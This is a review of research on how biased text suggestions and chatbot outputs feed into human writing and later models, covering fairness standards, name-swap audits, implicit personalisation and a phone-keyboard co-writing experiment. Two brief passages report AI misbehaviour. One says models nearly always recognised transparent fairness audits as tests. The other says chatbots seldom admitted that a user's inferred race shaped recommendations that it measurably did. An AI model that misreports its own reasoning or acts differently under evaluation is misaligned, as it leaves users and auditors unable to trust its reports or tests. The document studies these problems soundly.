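# Feedback Loops Between Biased Machine-Generated Text and Human Writing, and Their Long-Run Effects on Fairness

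## What is the feedback loop, and what is fairness over time?

A feedback loop occurs when a system's output returns to it as input. Software that suggests or drafts text can form such a loop with the people who use it. The software reproduces patterns from its training text, including stereotypes, which are overgeneralised views about a group of people. Users adopt some of the suggested wording. Their text then reaches readers, shapes the users' own later habits and may become training text for the next version. A stereotype that survives every step can sustain itself, and in some conditions it grows stronger with each round.

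Research on the feedback loop comes from natural language processing, human-computer interaction and algorithmic fairness, and it has mostly studied the loop's steps separately. The loop also makes fairness harder to measure, because a test usually examines one version of a system at one time, while the loop's effects build up across versions and over time.

### From a suggestion to the next model

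Suppose a phone user types "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that" and the keyboard offers "he". Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, used this opening in an experiment on predictive text. The suggestion comes from a language model, a program that calculates the probability of each possible next word, given the words so far. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on a very large body of text. If that text mostly refers to doctors as "he", the model gives "he" a high probability, and the keyboard shows the few most likely words for the user to tap.

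Picking only the most likely words can by itself exaggerate a pattern. If a model gives "he" a probability of 50% and "she" 30%, a program that always writes the most likely word will write "he" every time. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model or a loop produces a stronger group association than its input data contained.

The writer can tap the suggested word, type a different one or rephrase the sentence. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that the writer keeps. It may differ between a stereotype-conforming suggestion, such as "he" for the doctor, and a stereotype-challenging one, such as "she". Co-written text is anything a person writes while a system is offering suggestions. It includes text whose author rejected every suggestion, since seeing a word may influence what someone types next.

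Finished text can continue to influence people and later models. Its author may keep assuming that doctors are men after the suggestions stop, and its readers have read about one more male doctor. Baumler and Daumé are most concerned about children, whose beliefs are still forming, and about non-native speakers, who tend to accept more suggestions. A private message may go no further than its recipient, but a story or review posted online can enter a later model's training data, where it is hard to filter out. Baumler and Daumé point out that watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in machine-generated text so that developers can recognise it, would not help because a person wrote the words. A user who is tired of correcting the keyboard's suggestions may also switch them off, and then no longer contributes to improving them.

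The "he" is an assumption, and current models do not always behave that way. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examines stories by ten language models about people in 106 occupations. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the occupations and men in only five. On average, all ten models produced fewer men than either US labour statistics or people's own stereotypes would suggest. The loop can strengthen an association in either direction, so researchers have to establish what a given system suggests before they can say what the loop would reinforce.

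### Portrayal and allocation

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard terms for two kinds of harm. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. An example is a keyboard that keeps suggesting "he" for doctors. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups, as when a program turns down women who apply to medical school.

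Suggested text mainly risks representational harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) describes this as an effect on what people think of a group, and through that on the group's standing in society. One example is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. Such portrayals may also affect how resources and opportunities are allocated. In a standard model from social psychology, stereotypes contribute to prejudice, which contributes to discrimination, so a reader who has learned to picture doctors as men might later trust a female doctor less.

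Little direct evidence supports that last step for generated text. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. About 21% cited allocational harm as a motivation, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Others justified studying stereotypes by citing unmeasured effects on the screening of job applications. Two years later, *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) still found that researchers rarely benchmarked real-world disparities resulting from generated text. Blodgett and colleagues argue that demeaning groups or leaving them out is a harm in itself, whether or not anyone traces it to a lost job, because language helps keep social hierarchies in place.

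Language generation systems can harm people other than those described in the text. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes bias towards the people a text describes from bias towards the people who write it and the people it addresses. Most of the work it surveys dealt with the people described. A system that handles a writer's dialect worse than others harms that writer, even if every sentence it produces about other people is faultless.

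### Three ways for the loop to close

A chain of influence becomes a loop only when something the system has changed affects what happens in the next round. This can happen through people. A user who has picked up a habit from the suggestions brings it to later writing, where it shapes both the text they type before the next suggestion and their decision to accept it. This lasting influence on a person's writing or attitudes is called carry-over. It does not require retraining, so a model that its developers never update could still change its users.

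In the retraining loop, text that a model produced, or that people wrote with its help, becomes training data for a later model. This can happen without any change in human habits. For example, a company could train a new model on machine-written articles that no person ever read. But retraining a model on new text that its suggestions did not influence creates no feedback, even if the new text is as biased as the old.

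The participation loop changes who uses the system. People it serves badly leave, so later models learn less from people like them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of voice assistants that understand native speakers better than non-native ones. As non-native speakers give up, more of the developers' recordings come from native speakers, and the next version may understand non-native speakers even less well. This can happen even when all the recorded speech is human and nobody's beliefs or habits have changed. The problem is also hard for the developers to detect, because the people whose speech would reveal it are no longer in the data.

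Pagan and colleagues classified feedback loops by dividing the process behind an automated decision, such as whether to grant a loan, into stages and identifying which stage the decision feeds back into. They checked the classification against 24 papers that discuss feedback loops. Of its five kinds of loop, the individual, machine-learning-model and sampling loops correspond to carry-over, retraining and participation. Several loops can run at once in the same product, which makes their joint effect hard to predict. To see what one loop can do alone, the team simulated a platform with 1,000 users, who left if the system did not recommend a certain item to them. Each new user was more likely to come from the group that was larger at the time. The group with less initial interest in the item shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stayed near that level. The simulation concerns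 recommendations rather than writing, and its outcome follows from the rules the team chose. But it shows that a loop can turn an almost even user base into a very uneven one, and that it can settle there before either group disappears.

Research on language generation already included the idea by 2021, when Sheng and colleagues published a survey describing a deployment loop that favours communities with good internet access and widely used languages. Anyone may send corrections to Google Translate, for instance, but if the corrections and resulting improvements concentrate on languages that already have plenty of data, the gap in accuracy widens. People who don't get what they need from a translation tool or chatbot are also less likely to return, so its developers receive less feedback from them. This account is mainly about participation, and Sheng and colleagues argued for it without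 running an experiment on the loop. They also found very few studies that engaged meaningfully with the harm that had motivated them. They recorded one clear case of allocational harm, in which machine translation errors led to arrests, and said the effects of portrayal were difficult to quantify.

In more recent work, Baumler and Daumé tested the writer's choice, and *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested retraining, with a small model and synthetic biographies. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) connects the steps, claiming that biased outputs shape human decisions, that these decisions have biased outcomes, and that the outcomes enter the next model's data. The claim is plausible, but it combines findings from different systems and different people. None of these works follows one group of users and one deployed product through the whole loop.

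### What counts as fair text

Whether "he" is an unfair suggestion depends on the standard of comparison. Demographic parity requires an outcome to be equally frequent across groups, so male and female doctors should appear equally often. If the standard is instead agreement with real-world statistics, about a quarter of the detectives in a keyboard's suggestions should be women, since women made up 26.3% of detectives in the United States in 2023. A third standard is accuracy about the individual, which requires a text to state what is true of the person concerned and not to specify what its source leaves open.

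In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) show how much measured bias depends on the benchmark. They prompted six leading models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual chief executives and 49.8% of the resident population, and an equal split would be 50.0%. The models exceeded all three benchmarks, by the widest margin against the share of actual chief executives. A model that made 40% of its executives women would overrepresent them by that benchmark but underrepresent them by the other two.

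Zheng and colleagues defend the resident population as the target for open-ended prompts of this kind. They argue that an invented executive is not a sample from the workforce, and that the workforce figure is itself partly a product of discrimination and barriers to entry. Matching that figure makes sense if the purpose is to simulate a workforce or reconstruct a period in history, but someone has to defend that purpose. They are also wary of equal splits, because the result depends on how one draws the categories. Dividing one ethnic category into two, for example, raises its members' combined share. Their own position assumes that a character described as living in a country represents that country's public. They acknowledge that a critic could reject this premise, and they do not present their target as the only defensible one.

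Labour statistics remain a common benchmark because they are easy to obtain. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) uses them to audit personas that four models generated for 41 occupations. It warns that matching the statistics is not the same as being fair, and that departing from them is not automatically harmful. Some departures are plainly troubling, however, such as all four models making housekeepers almost exclusively Hispanic.

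Accuracy about the individual can conflict with both of the other standards. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model that summarises text on Apple devices with more than 70,000 passages, each containing two people of different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. A correct summary would have kept the ambiguity, as The Decoder explained. In 77% of cases the summary tied the pronoun to one profession, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, or roughly half of all the passages. According to AppleInsider, the assumptions closely match the make-up of the US workforce. A summary can therefore agree with national statistics and still include a claim about a particular nurse that was not in the original text.

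Leaving gender out also has consequences. The University of Washington (2026) described a study in which six models completed a sentence about a talking animal thousands of times. The models used "it", or no pronoun at all, so often that the study's senior author said they had "basically erased female animal characters". The researchers hypothesize that developers chose this neutrality to avoid bias, but the companies' methods are largely secret.

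Part of the difficulty is that a system cannot tell from an unfinished sentence which standard applies. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, distinguish descriptive tests, about the world as it is, from normative tests, about the world as it should be. More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed fell into neither class, because they measured associations without specifying which world the output should reflect. Some models adjust when the request is explicit. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, presented six models with 697 pairs of equally qualified candidates and asked who was likely to succeed and who should succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the pair equally far more often when asked who should succeed than when asked who was likely to, with an average difference of 0.55 in the rate.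 For GPT-5.5 the difference was close to zero, or slightly negative if the prompt required a single choice. Someone typing a message does not tell the keyboard which standard to use. If the message is a short story, the doctor has no true gender, so a suggestion cannot get it wrong. Someone describing a real appointment knows the doctor's gender, and a suggestion is more likely to influence how they describe the doctor's manner than to change the gender they write.

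### One test or many rounds

Snapshot fairness applies any of these standards to one version of a system at one time. Long-run fairness concerns the whole sequence of outcomes as the system and its users influence each other. A keyboard can have snapshot fairness without long-run fairness. Suppose it suggests "he" and "she" equally often for doctors, and writers keep 90% of the "he" suggestions and 60% of the "she" suggestions (these numbers are invented). If writers leave the gender out whenever they reject a suggestion, men make up 60% of the doctors whose gender is given in the finished text. If each new model then suggests pronouns in the same proportions as the previous round's text, and writers behave as before, that share rises to 69% after the second round and 77% after the third.

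Real training data also contain older text, and real writers often type a pronoun of their own, so the actual trend may be less steep or even go in a different direction. There is evidence for the unequal acceptance, though. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if women made up 26.3% of the detectives a keyboard suggested, they would make up only 17.7% of the detectives in the finished stories. A developer who tested only the suggestions would report that they matched the workforce.

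Pagan and colleagues attribute many failures of this sort to fairness corrections designed for a system that doesn't change. But feedback can also repair a bias. In another of their simulations, a platform began by underestimating one group's interest in an item, and click data gradually corrected the mistake until the error was close to zero after 50,000 steps. That platform would have failed a fairness test at the start and passed one at the end. Long-run fairness also has to account for the period in between, when the system was still misjudging people, so anyone defining a formal measure of it must decide how much weight to give those early errors relative to a fair end state.

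## How does generated text stereotype the people who use it?

A keyboard that suggests "he" for a doctor may misrepresent the person being written about. A model may also pick up signs of which social groups the person typing belongs to, and write differently for them. Researchers who study this measure what text a system offers to different users, which is the first step of the feedback loop. They mostly don't study whether users then accept the text.

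### Described, writing or addressed

When software refers to a doctor as "he", it stereotypes the people a text describes. It can also stereotype the writer. For example, it might continue an opening in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, more negatively than the same opening in another variety. Groenwold and colleagues tested for this in 2020 by comparing the sentiment of the continuations, according to Sheng and colleagues. Suggestions can also be wrong for the writer's culture, as when a system offers Western festivals to a writer in India. A chatbot stereotypes the people it addresses if Mary and John ask it the same question and it advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.

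*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's audit of its own models, uses "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the user and "third-person fairness" for fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants. In a chat these roles overlap. Someone who asks for help with a résumé, for example, is both the user and the person it describes. If Lakisha asks for a reference letter for Emily, the draft affects Emily's chances, but it is also unfair to Lakisha if it is weaker than the draft another user would have received. A test that looks only at how the letter portrays Emily would miss the unfairness to Lakisha.

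### From a cue to a group to a text

Language models learn which words tend to occur together, including which names, hobbies and turns of phrase accompany which others. A user's message, or a profile that the chatbot has stored, contains such cues. The cues make some groups more likely than others, and the model then favours wording that is common in text about or by the likely group. A simplified formula for this is

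P(text | cues) = Σ P(text | group) × P(group | cues),

where the sum runs over all the groups the user might belong to. P(group | cues) is the probability of a group given the cues, and P(text | group) is the probability of a certain text for a user from that group. A real model does not carry out this sum as a separate step. The formula also assumes that cues matter only because of the group they point to, whereas someone who mentions Korean pop music has also revealed a taste in music.

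Eloundou and colleagues found an example in public chat data, where a user had asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering projects, and the mix depended on the user's name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives education projects to 60% of users it treats as women and 20% of users it treats as men, and that Ashley and Anthony both ask without mentioning a profession. If the model has a 90% chance of treating Ashley as a woman, she gets education projects with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.56. If it has a 5% chance of treating Anthony as a woman, his probability is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.22.

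The model may wrongly assume that Ashley is a woman. It may also be right about that but wrong about her work, since she could design circuits for a living. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5" to "some" in the request, the difference between the two names disappeared, so a single striking example is weak evidence about a model.

Even when a model guesses a user's group correctly, it can produce a caricature, because its text then reflects how it writes about that group in general. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) examines what five models write when they speak as people from different groups. The texts for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas varied less and contained more of the words that statistically set a group apart. For Hispanic personas, up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

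### What the display does to a probability

A system that shows only the most likely option turns a leaning towards "he" into a rule, and it also widens differences between users. In the invented ECE example, such a system gives every Ashley education projects and every Anthony engineering projects, so a gap of 34 percentage points grows to 100.

Many chatbots instead pick words at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls the adjustment. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. If "he" has a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3, a temperature of 1 leaves both unchanged. At 0.8, which Eloundou and colleagues used for ChatGPT's responses, the probability of "he" rises to 0.74, and at 0.5 it rises to 0.84. As the temperature approaches zero, "he" appears every time. A keyboard that suggests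 three words might show both pronouns, in which case only their order favours "he".

Common bias scores can miss this. Sheng and colleagues generated text from three older models, using four methods of choosing words, and scored it for bias on several measures. On three of the measures, text from methods that search for the most probable wording scored as less biased than text from random sampling. But those methods also produce less varied text, and none of the measures accounted for variety, so the better scores may partly reflect repetition.

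### Audits that change only the name

Eloundou and colleagues audited ChatGPT using 1.1 million opening messages that subscribers wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. They generated new replies to the same messages under different user names. Names are a realistic cue because ChatGPT can store a user's name from an earlier conversation, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The researchers then gave pairs of replies to a second model, GPT-4o, without showing which name had produced which reply. They had it judge whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype.

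Chance alone produces some stereotyped pairs. If women and men both get education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, a quarter of random pairs will have education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter will have the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this case.

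On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing a story, where it exceeded 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The five other models stayed below 1% on every task. The audit found no significant difference between genders or races in the quality of the replies, including their accuracy and clarity. Its results on race are less certain, since GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human raters much better for gender (a correlation of 0.86) than for comparisons of Hispanic and White names (0.34). Even a rate this low could matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Eloundou and colleagues point out that small biases could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate even if no individual user can detect them.

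The rates are low in large part because of the later stages of training, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers. Before those stages, GPT-4o mini's answer to "What is 44:4" described a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa, and mentioned chromosomes and genetic algorithms for a user named Anthony. The finished model gave both users the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Across four models and a selection of tasks, stereotype scores were roughly three to twelve times lower after this training.

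The same GPT-4o mini nevertheless produced clear gender differences when a task left more for it to invent. In June 2024, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had the model write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age (*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, 2025). The names included Allison Baker and Matthew Owens (Science News, *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*). On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce.

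Guilbeault and colleagues then had the model score the résumés. Older applicants received higher scores, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men. The researchers warn that this preference for younger women and older men could help women into junior jobs and keep them out of senior ones. The result also shows how one biased output can feed another inside a single product, without any retraining. The figures apply best to drafts that start from little more than a name and a job title, because real applicants usually supply their own work history, which leaves less for the model to make up. OpenAI's method might not have caught the problem, because a gap of 1.6 years is hard to see in any one pair of résumés.

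Other audits have found little or no stereotyping. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) had six models play a librarian answering emails signed with different names. Each model wrote about 2,000 to 2,500 replies. The researchers trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to guess the sender's group from the reply alone. If the replies did not depend on the sender's race, a classifier choosing among six groups should be right 16.7% of the time. The only statistically significant result was 18.6%, for Llama 3.1, and no individual word explained it. One model showed a slight stereotypical difference between women and men.

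This compares well with human librarians, who in earlier audits gave less complete and less courteous answers to people with African American or Arab names. But the test was unlikely to reveal bias. The emails asked for facts such as a city's population or the origin of a team's name. The surname was the main cue to race, and the sampling method could label someone called Wang as White or Black. Some names were therefore weak evidence of the group they were meant to represent, so P(group | cues) in the formula may hardly have changed.

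Audits of how models judge other people have also given mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit in which Black women received the least advantageous outcomes across 42 prompt templates. It also describes one with more than 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, varying only the applicant's name. After correction for the number of tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect. Their method did track artificial disparities they had planted to check that it could detect real ones. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

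They also found that the models nearly always recognised a transparent audit as one. A null result from such an audit is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use, where nothing signals a test. Models that treat applicants fairly may also still treat users unfairly. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), models did not refuse any request for everyday advice from any identity group, but their replies differed between groups in warmth and in how much they hedged.

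### Hobbies, cultural references and dialect

People reveal more about themselves than their names. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations in which users asked three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup or beer. To find out what the model had inferred, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a user's likely group from the numbers the model computes while processing text (its activations).

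After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Google's Gemma classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Meta's Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When users asked directly about their own race, gender or age, at most 2% of answers named the stereotyped group. But the stereotypes appeared in answers to less direct requests. When a user asked for a story about themselves visiting a festival "from my culture", Llama described Korean street food and K-pop.

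Stating one's identity reduced stereotyping but did not always prevent it. For example, a man who says he is a man and then talks about designing clothes may still get text written for a woman. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests typical of another, the probe found the wrong gender in Llama in up to 38.6% of cases. Gemma's replies to indirect requests also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

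In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) provide evidence that models use the information probes find in them, which probing alone cannot prove. They gave five open models pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as slang, food or cultural references, then asked for five film recommendations. The more a cue changed a model's internal activations, the more the recommendations tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Removing the part of the activations linked to a cue reduced the cue's influence in some models, though not for every kind of cue.

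Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the film recommendations of all five models. Cues associated with White users had no significant effect in any model, which suggests that the default recommendations already resembled those given to White users. Race and gender cues also interacted. In Llama, replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share of films with racially stereotyped content by 26 percentage points if the user also seemed to be a woman, but by only 10 points if the user seemed to be a man. An audit that tests race and gender separately would not reveal this difference.

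The evidence on dialect is less consistent. Yan and colleagues cite a finding by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) that dialect features alone led models to propose harsher sentences in hypothetical criminal cases and to assign speakers less prestigious jobs. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found a much weaker effect when they sent about 120,000 requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations to seven chatbots. Dialect alone barely changed the recommendations, while references to things associated with a racial group consistently shifted them towards places where more people of that group live or study.

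The difference may come from the task, since sentencing someone involves judging them, whereas recommending a university is meant to help them. Kantharuban and colleagues also varied mainly grammar, and other dialect features might have had more effect. Dialect made almost no difference to which universities the chatbots recommended, but it did change their explanations, which a measure of the universities alone would have missed. The chatbots emphasized part-time work more for Black students and lenient admissions more for Hispanic students, although all the simulated students had the same concerns about cost.

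### Personalisation or stereotyping?

Eloundou and colleagues give arguments for and against adapting responses to the group a user probably belongs to, judging by their name. Adapting may give people what they want more often. But nobody can reliably tell a person's group from a name, which is a simple reason to ignore the associations that names carry.

Both arguments can be correct, as the ECE example shows. Suppose the invented figures also describe what users want, so that 60 of every 100 women who ask want education projects, as do 20 of every 100 men, and the rest want engineering projects. A system that gives everyone the more popular answer shows engineering projects to all 200 people, which is wrong for 60 women and 20 men. A system that knows each user's gender and gives each group the answer most of its members want is wrong for 40 women and 20 men. Adapting to gender reduces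 the total number of errors from 80 to 60, and the whole reduction is among women. But the 40 women who want engineering projects used to get the right answer and now get the wrong one every time. The system could avoid all of these errors by asking which ECE the user means.

Ignoring users' identity also has drawbacks. In tests by Kantharuban and colleagues, users who gave no racial cue got recommendations with about the same share of White residents or students as users who said they were White. Other users therefore had to disclose their race to get results matched as well as those White users could get without disclosing theirs. A Black student who asks for universities with a large Black community has requested personalisation, and a chatbot that disregarded this would serve that student worse.

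The objection is stronger when the user has not asked the system to adapt. Kantharuban and colleagues cite redlining, the practice of denying housing and services to minority groups outside certain areas of American cities, and warn against assuming that race determines where someone wants to live. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) objects that inferring a background from hints in a prompt reduces people to "feature vectors", and that users may not know it is happening. Neplenbroek and colleagues accept that adapting can help but argue that it should never rest on stereotypes alone, and that users should be able to see and control what a system infers about them. In a less contentious case, the library audit found that models wrote differently to professors and undergraduates. Wang and colleagues regard this as ordinary professional courtesy, since the emails stated the sender's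 role.

Much therefore depends on whether the user supplied the information for that purpose and can correct it. The user will find it hard to correct if the system misdescribes what it did. After each set of recommendations, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the chatbot whether the user's race had influenced it. When the request contained only indirect cues, the chatbots acknowledged an influence at most 7.7% of the time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not acknowledge an influence, the neighbourhoods it recommended to Black users were on average 17.1% Black, compared with 12.5% when the request contained no racial cue.

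## Do stereotyped suggestions change what people write?

A suggestion can affect readers and later models only through the finished text. The writer may ignore it, or accept a word they were about to type anyway. To measure the effect of suggestions, researchers compare co-written text with text that similar people write unaided. Most such experiments have tested whether suggestions make writing more positive or more predictable. Baumler and Daumé, who know of no earlier experiment on social stereotypes in co-writing, found that suggestions that challenged a stereotype often changed what people wrote, while suggestions that conformed to it made no significant difference.

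### An experiment on a phone keyboard

Baumler and Daumé recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the stories of the 414 who finished the study and passed an attention check. Everyone wrote on a smartphone with an on-screen keyboard the researchers had built. The keyboard showed 340 people up to three suggested next words, as an ordinary phone does, and showed the other 74 no suggestions.

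Each participant continued seven story openings, adding at least 100 characters to each. Four openings left a character's gender to the writer. These characters were a doctor, a newly elected president, a detective's partner, and the person "Joe" or "Sherry" was happy to be marrying. The other three openings named a student, a teacher or a speaker at a town hall meeting, and left open a trait such as how competitive or likable that person was. A server fault spoiled the records of 33 stories, leaving 2,865.

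The suggestions came from Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small language model made by Meta. Hidden instructions steered it towards a particular kind of character, such as a female detective. The software chose these instructions at random for each story, so the same person could get stereotype-conforming suggestions in one story and stereotype-challenging ones in the next. This made it harder for participants to guess what the study was about. The researchers warned anyone who let the suggestions write more than 90% of a story, and 28.5% of those who had suggestions received this warning. In the median participant's stories, about 45% of the words matched a suggestion.

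A larger model, Llama 3 70B, then labelled the stories. For each story, it estimated the probability that a given statement was true, such as that the doctor is a woman or has a traditionally feminine name. The researchers counted a statement as true if the probability was above 80%. A story that never indicated the doctor's gender was labelled as neither female nor male. The researchers corrected some recurring errors by hand and had ten graduate students judge 560 pairs of story and statement. For gender, agreement between the students and the model was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels therefore contain some mistakes, but if these are equally common with every kind of suggestion, they would make differences look smaller rather than create them.

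### What the stories contained

The table shows how many stereotype-conforming characters participants wrote for each stereotype-challenging one. For the detective's partner, the president and the doctor, this is the number of men per woman. For the weddings, it is the number of opposite-sex partners per same-sex partner.

| Character | Conforming suggestions | No suggestions | Challenging suggestions |
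|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 10.29 | 6.44 | 1.37 |
| President | 34.33 | 14.67 | 2.38 |
| Doctor | 7.56 | 6.33 | 1.23 |
| Joe's partner | 11.17 | 12.00 | 3.00 |
| Sherry's partner | 8.25 | 5.67 | 1.44 |

Challenging suggestions significantly changed the characters in every case except Joe's wedding, where the ratio moved the same way but not significantly. The ratio never fell to one, although for the doctor and Sherry's partner the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Even when every participant received suggestions for a female president, they wrote more than twice as many male presidents as female ones. Baumler and Daumé regard these results as an upper limit on what changing the suggestions can achieve, because developers are unlikely to release a keyboard that only suggests women.

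Conforming suggestions did not significantly change the number of men or women in any row. People whose keyboard kept suggesting men wrote about as many male and female characters as people who wrote without suggestions.

The ratios leave out stories that never mention the character's gender, which were the majority of the doctor stories. The story counts here and below follow from the published ratios and test statistics. Of 73 doctor stories written without suggestions, 19 had a man, 3 had a woman and 51 did not specify. With challenging suggestions, 43 of 175 stories had a man and 35 had a woman. The share of stories with a female doctor rose from 4% to 20%, while the share with a male doctor stayed at about a quarter. The additional women mostly replaced doctors of unspecified gender. In the detective and president stories, however, the share of men fell. Men made up 79% of detectives'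 partners in the unassisted stories and 53% in those with challenging suggestions, with partners of unspecified gender included in the totals.

Conforming suggestions may have had a similar effect on doctors. The share of stories with a male doctor was 26% without suggestions and 43% with conforming ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.052). Female doctors also became slightly more common, so the ratio hardly changed. Baumler and Daumé suspect this is because unassisted writers seldom gave the doctor a gender. If the effect is real, readers of the co-written stories would encounter many more male doctors, but a comparison of men with women would barely show the increase.

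### Unequal acceptance

Suggestions that challenged the stereotype did not produce gender parity because writers overrode so many of them. When the keyboard suggested women, 86 of the 149 detectives' partners with a stated gender (58%) were still men. When it suggested men, in line with the stereotype, only 14 of 158 (9%) were women.

Some of those writers may have typed a name or pronoun before the keyboard offered one. Baumler and Daumé therefore also checked whether writers accepted each suggested word that would have settled a character's gender. Writers accepted words that would have made the character a woman significantly less often. The difference in acceptance rates was 0.48 standard deviations for the detective's partner, 0.44 for the president and 0.18 for the doctor. Conventionally, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. For the weddings, writers rejected a suggested husband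 for Joe more often than a suggested wife for Sherry.

Unequal acceptance means that developers cannot set the balance of the stories simply by setting the balance of the suggestions. Among detectives' partners with a stated gender, women made up 8.9% when the keyboard was suggesting only men and 42.3% when it was suggesting only women. Baumler and Daumé draw a straight line between these two results:

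share of women in stories = 8.9% + 33.4% × (share of women in suggestions).

A keyboard that suggested women 26.3% of the time, matching their share of real detective jobs, would therefore produce about 17.7% women in the stories (8.9 + 33.4 × 0.263). To get 26.3% in the stories, it would have to suggest women about 52% of the time ((26.3 − 8.9) / 33.4), or about twice their share of the real jobs. Suggesting women and men equally often would produce about 25.5% women. No mixture of suggestions would produce 50%, and the shortfall could compound if later models learned from the stories.

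The experiment tested only the two ends of the line, and the true relationship may be curved. Writers also never saw "he" and "she" suggested side by side, as they might on a real keyboard. Baumler and Daumé expect that writers would choose the suggestion that challenges the stereotype even less often if the one that conforms to it were next to it.

The writers' beliefs explain part of the difference. After the stories and a one-minute break, participants rated how competent their ten closest friends consider women and men to be. Asking about friends makes people less likely to give the answer they think is expected of them. With challenging suggestions, participants who reported that women were seen as more competent wrote significantly more female detectives than those who reported the opposite, and perhaps more female doctors, but not more female presidents. The participants' own gender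 made no significant difference. People with only elementary English overrode suggestions of all kinds less often than any other group.

Unequal acceptance also occurs outside writing. Baumler and Daumé cite experiments in which people preferred gender-stereotyped career recommendations over ones that developers had corrected. They also cite an experiment in which people whose own decisions were more gender-biased relied more on a gender-biased system.

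A competing explanation is that suggestions may come too late to change what people write. Someone who has typed "Bill married his long-time" may already have "girlfriend" in mind when "boyfriend" is suggested, whatever they think of same-sex couples. Timing cannot account for most of the result. Writers settled a character's gender with their first word in about 35% of cases and within their first five words in 63%. At that point, they had seen almost the same text whichever suggestions they were getting.

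Writers could also accept a character's gender and reject the rest of the suggestion. The hidden instructions for the president also specified whether the character was benevolent or threatening. When the keyboard suggested a threatening woman, participants wrote significantly more women, but made them benevolent. Only 8 of the 162 stories written with threatening suggestions of either gender contained a threatening president. When the keyboard suggested an unconfident male doctor, writers tended to keep the man but leave out the lack of confidence. The benevolent female presidents would look like progress if only the number of women were counted, but kindness is itself part of the stereotype of women.

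### How much the null result can show

The experiment had too few unassisted stories to show that conforming suggestions do no harm. The small number also affects another result. When participants wrote with suggestions, an automatic classifier rated Thomas, at the town hall meeting, as significantly more of a leader than Rebecca, but without suggestions the difference was not significant. Baumler and Daumé take this as a sign that the model's bias may have carried over into the text. However, the gap was about 0.42 standard deviations in both cases. It was significant only with suggestions because there were 334 stories written with them and 74 without.

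The same caution applies to the detectives, since the comparison uses 73 unassisted stories and 171 with conforming suggestions. Among the partners whose gender the writers gave, 9 of 67 were women in the unassisted stories (13.4%), compared with 14 of 158 in the stories with conforming suggestions (8.9%). If that difference is real, conforming suggestions reduced the share of women by about a third.

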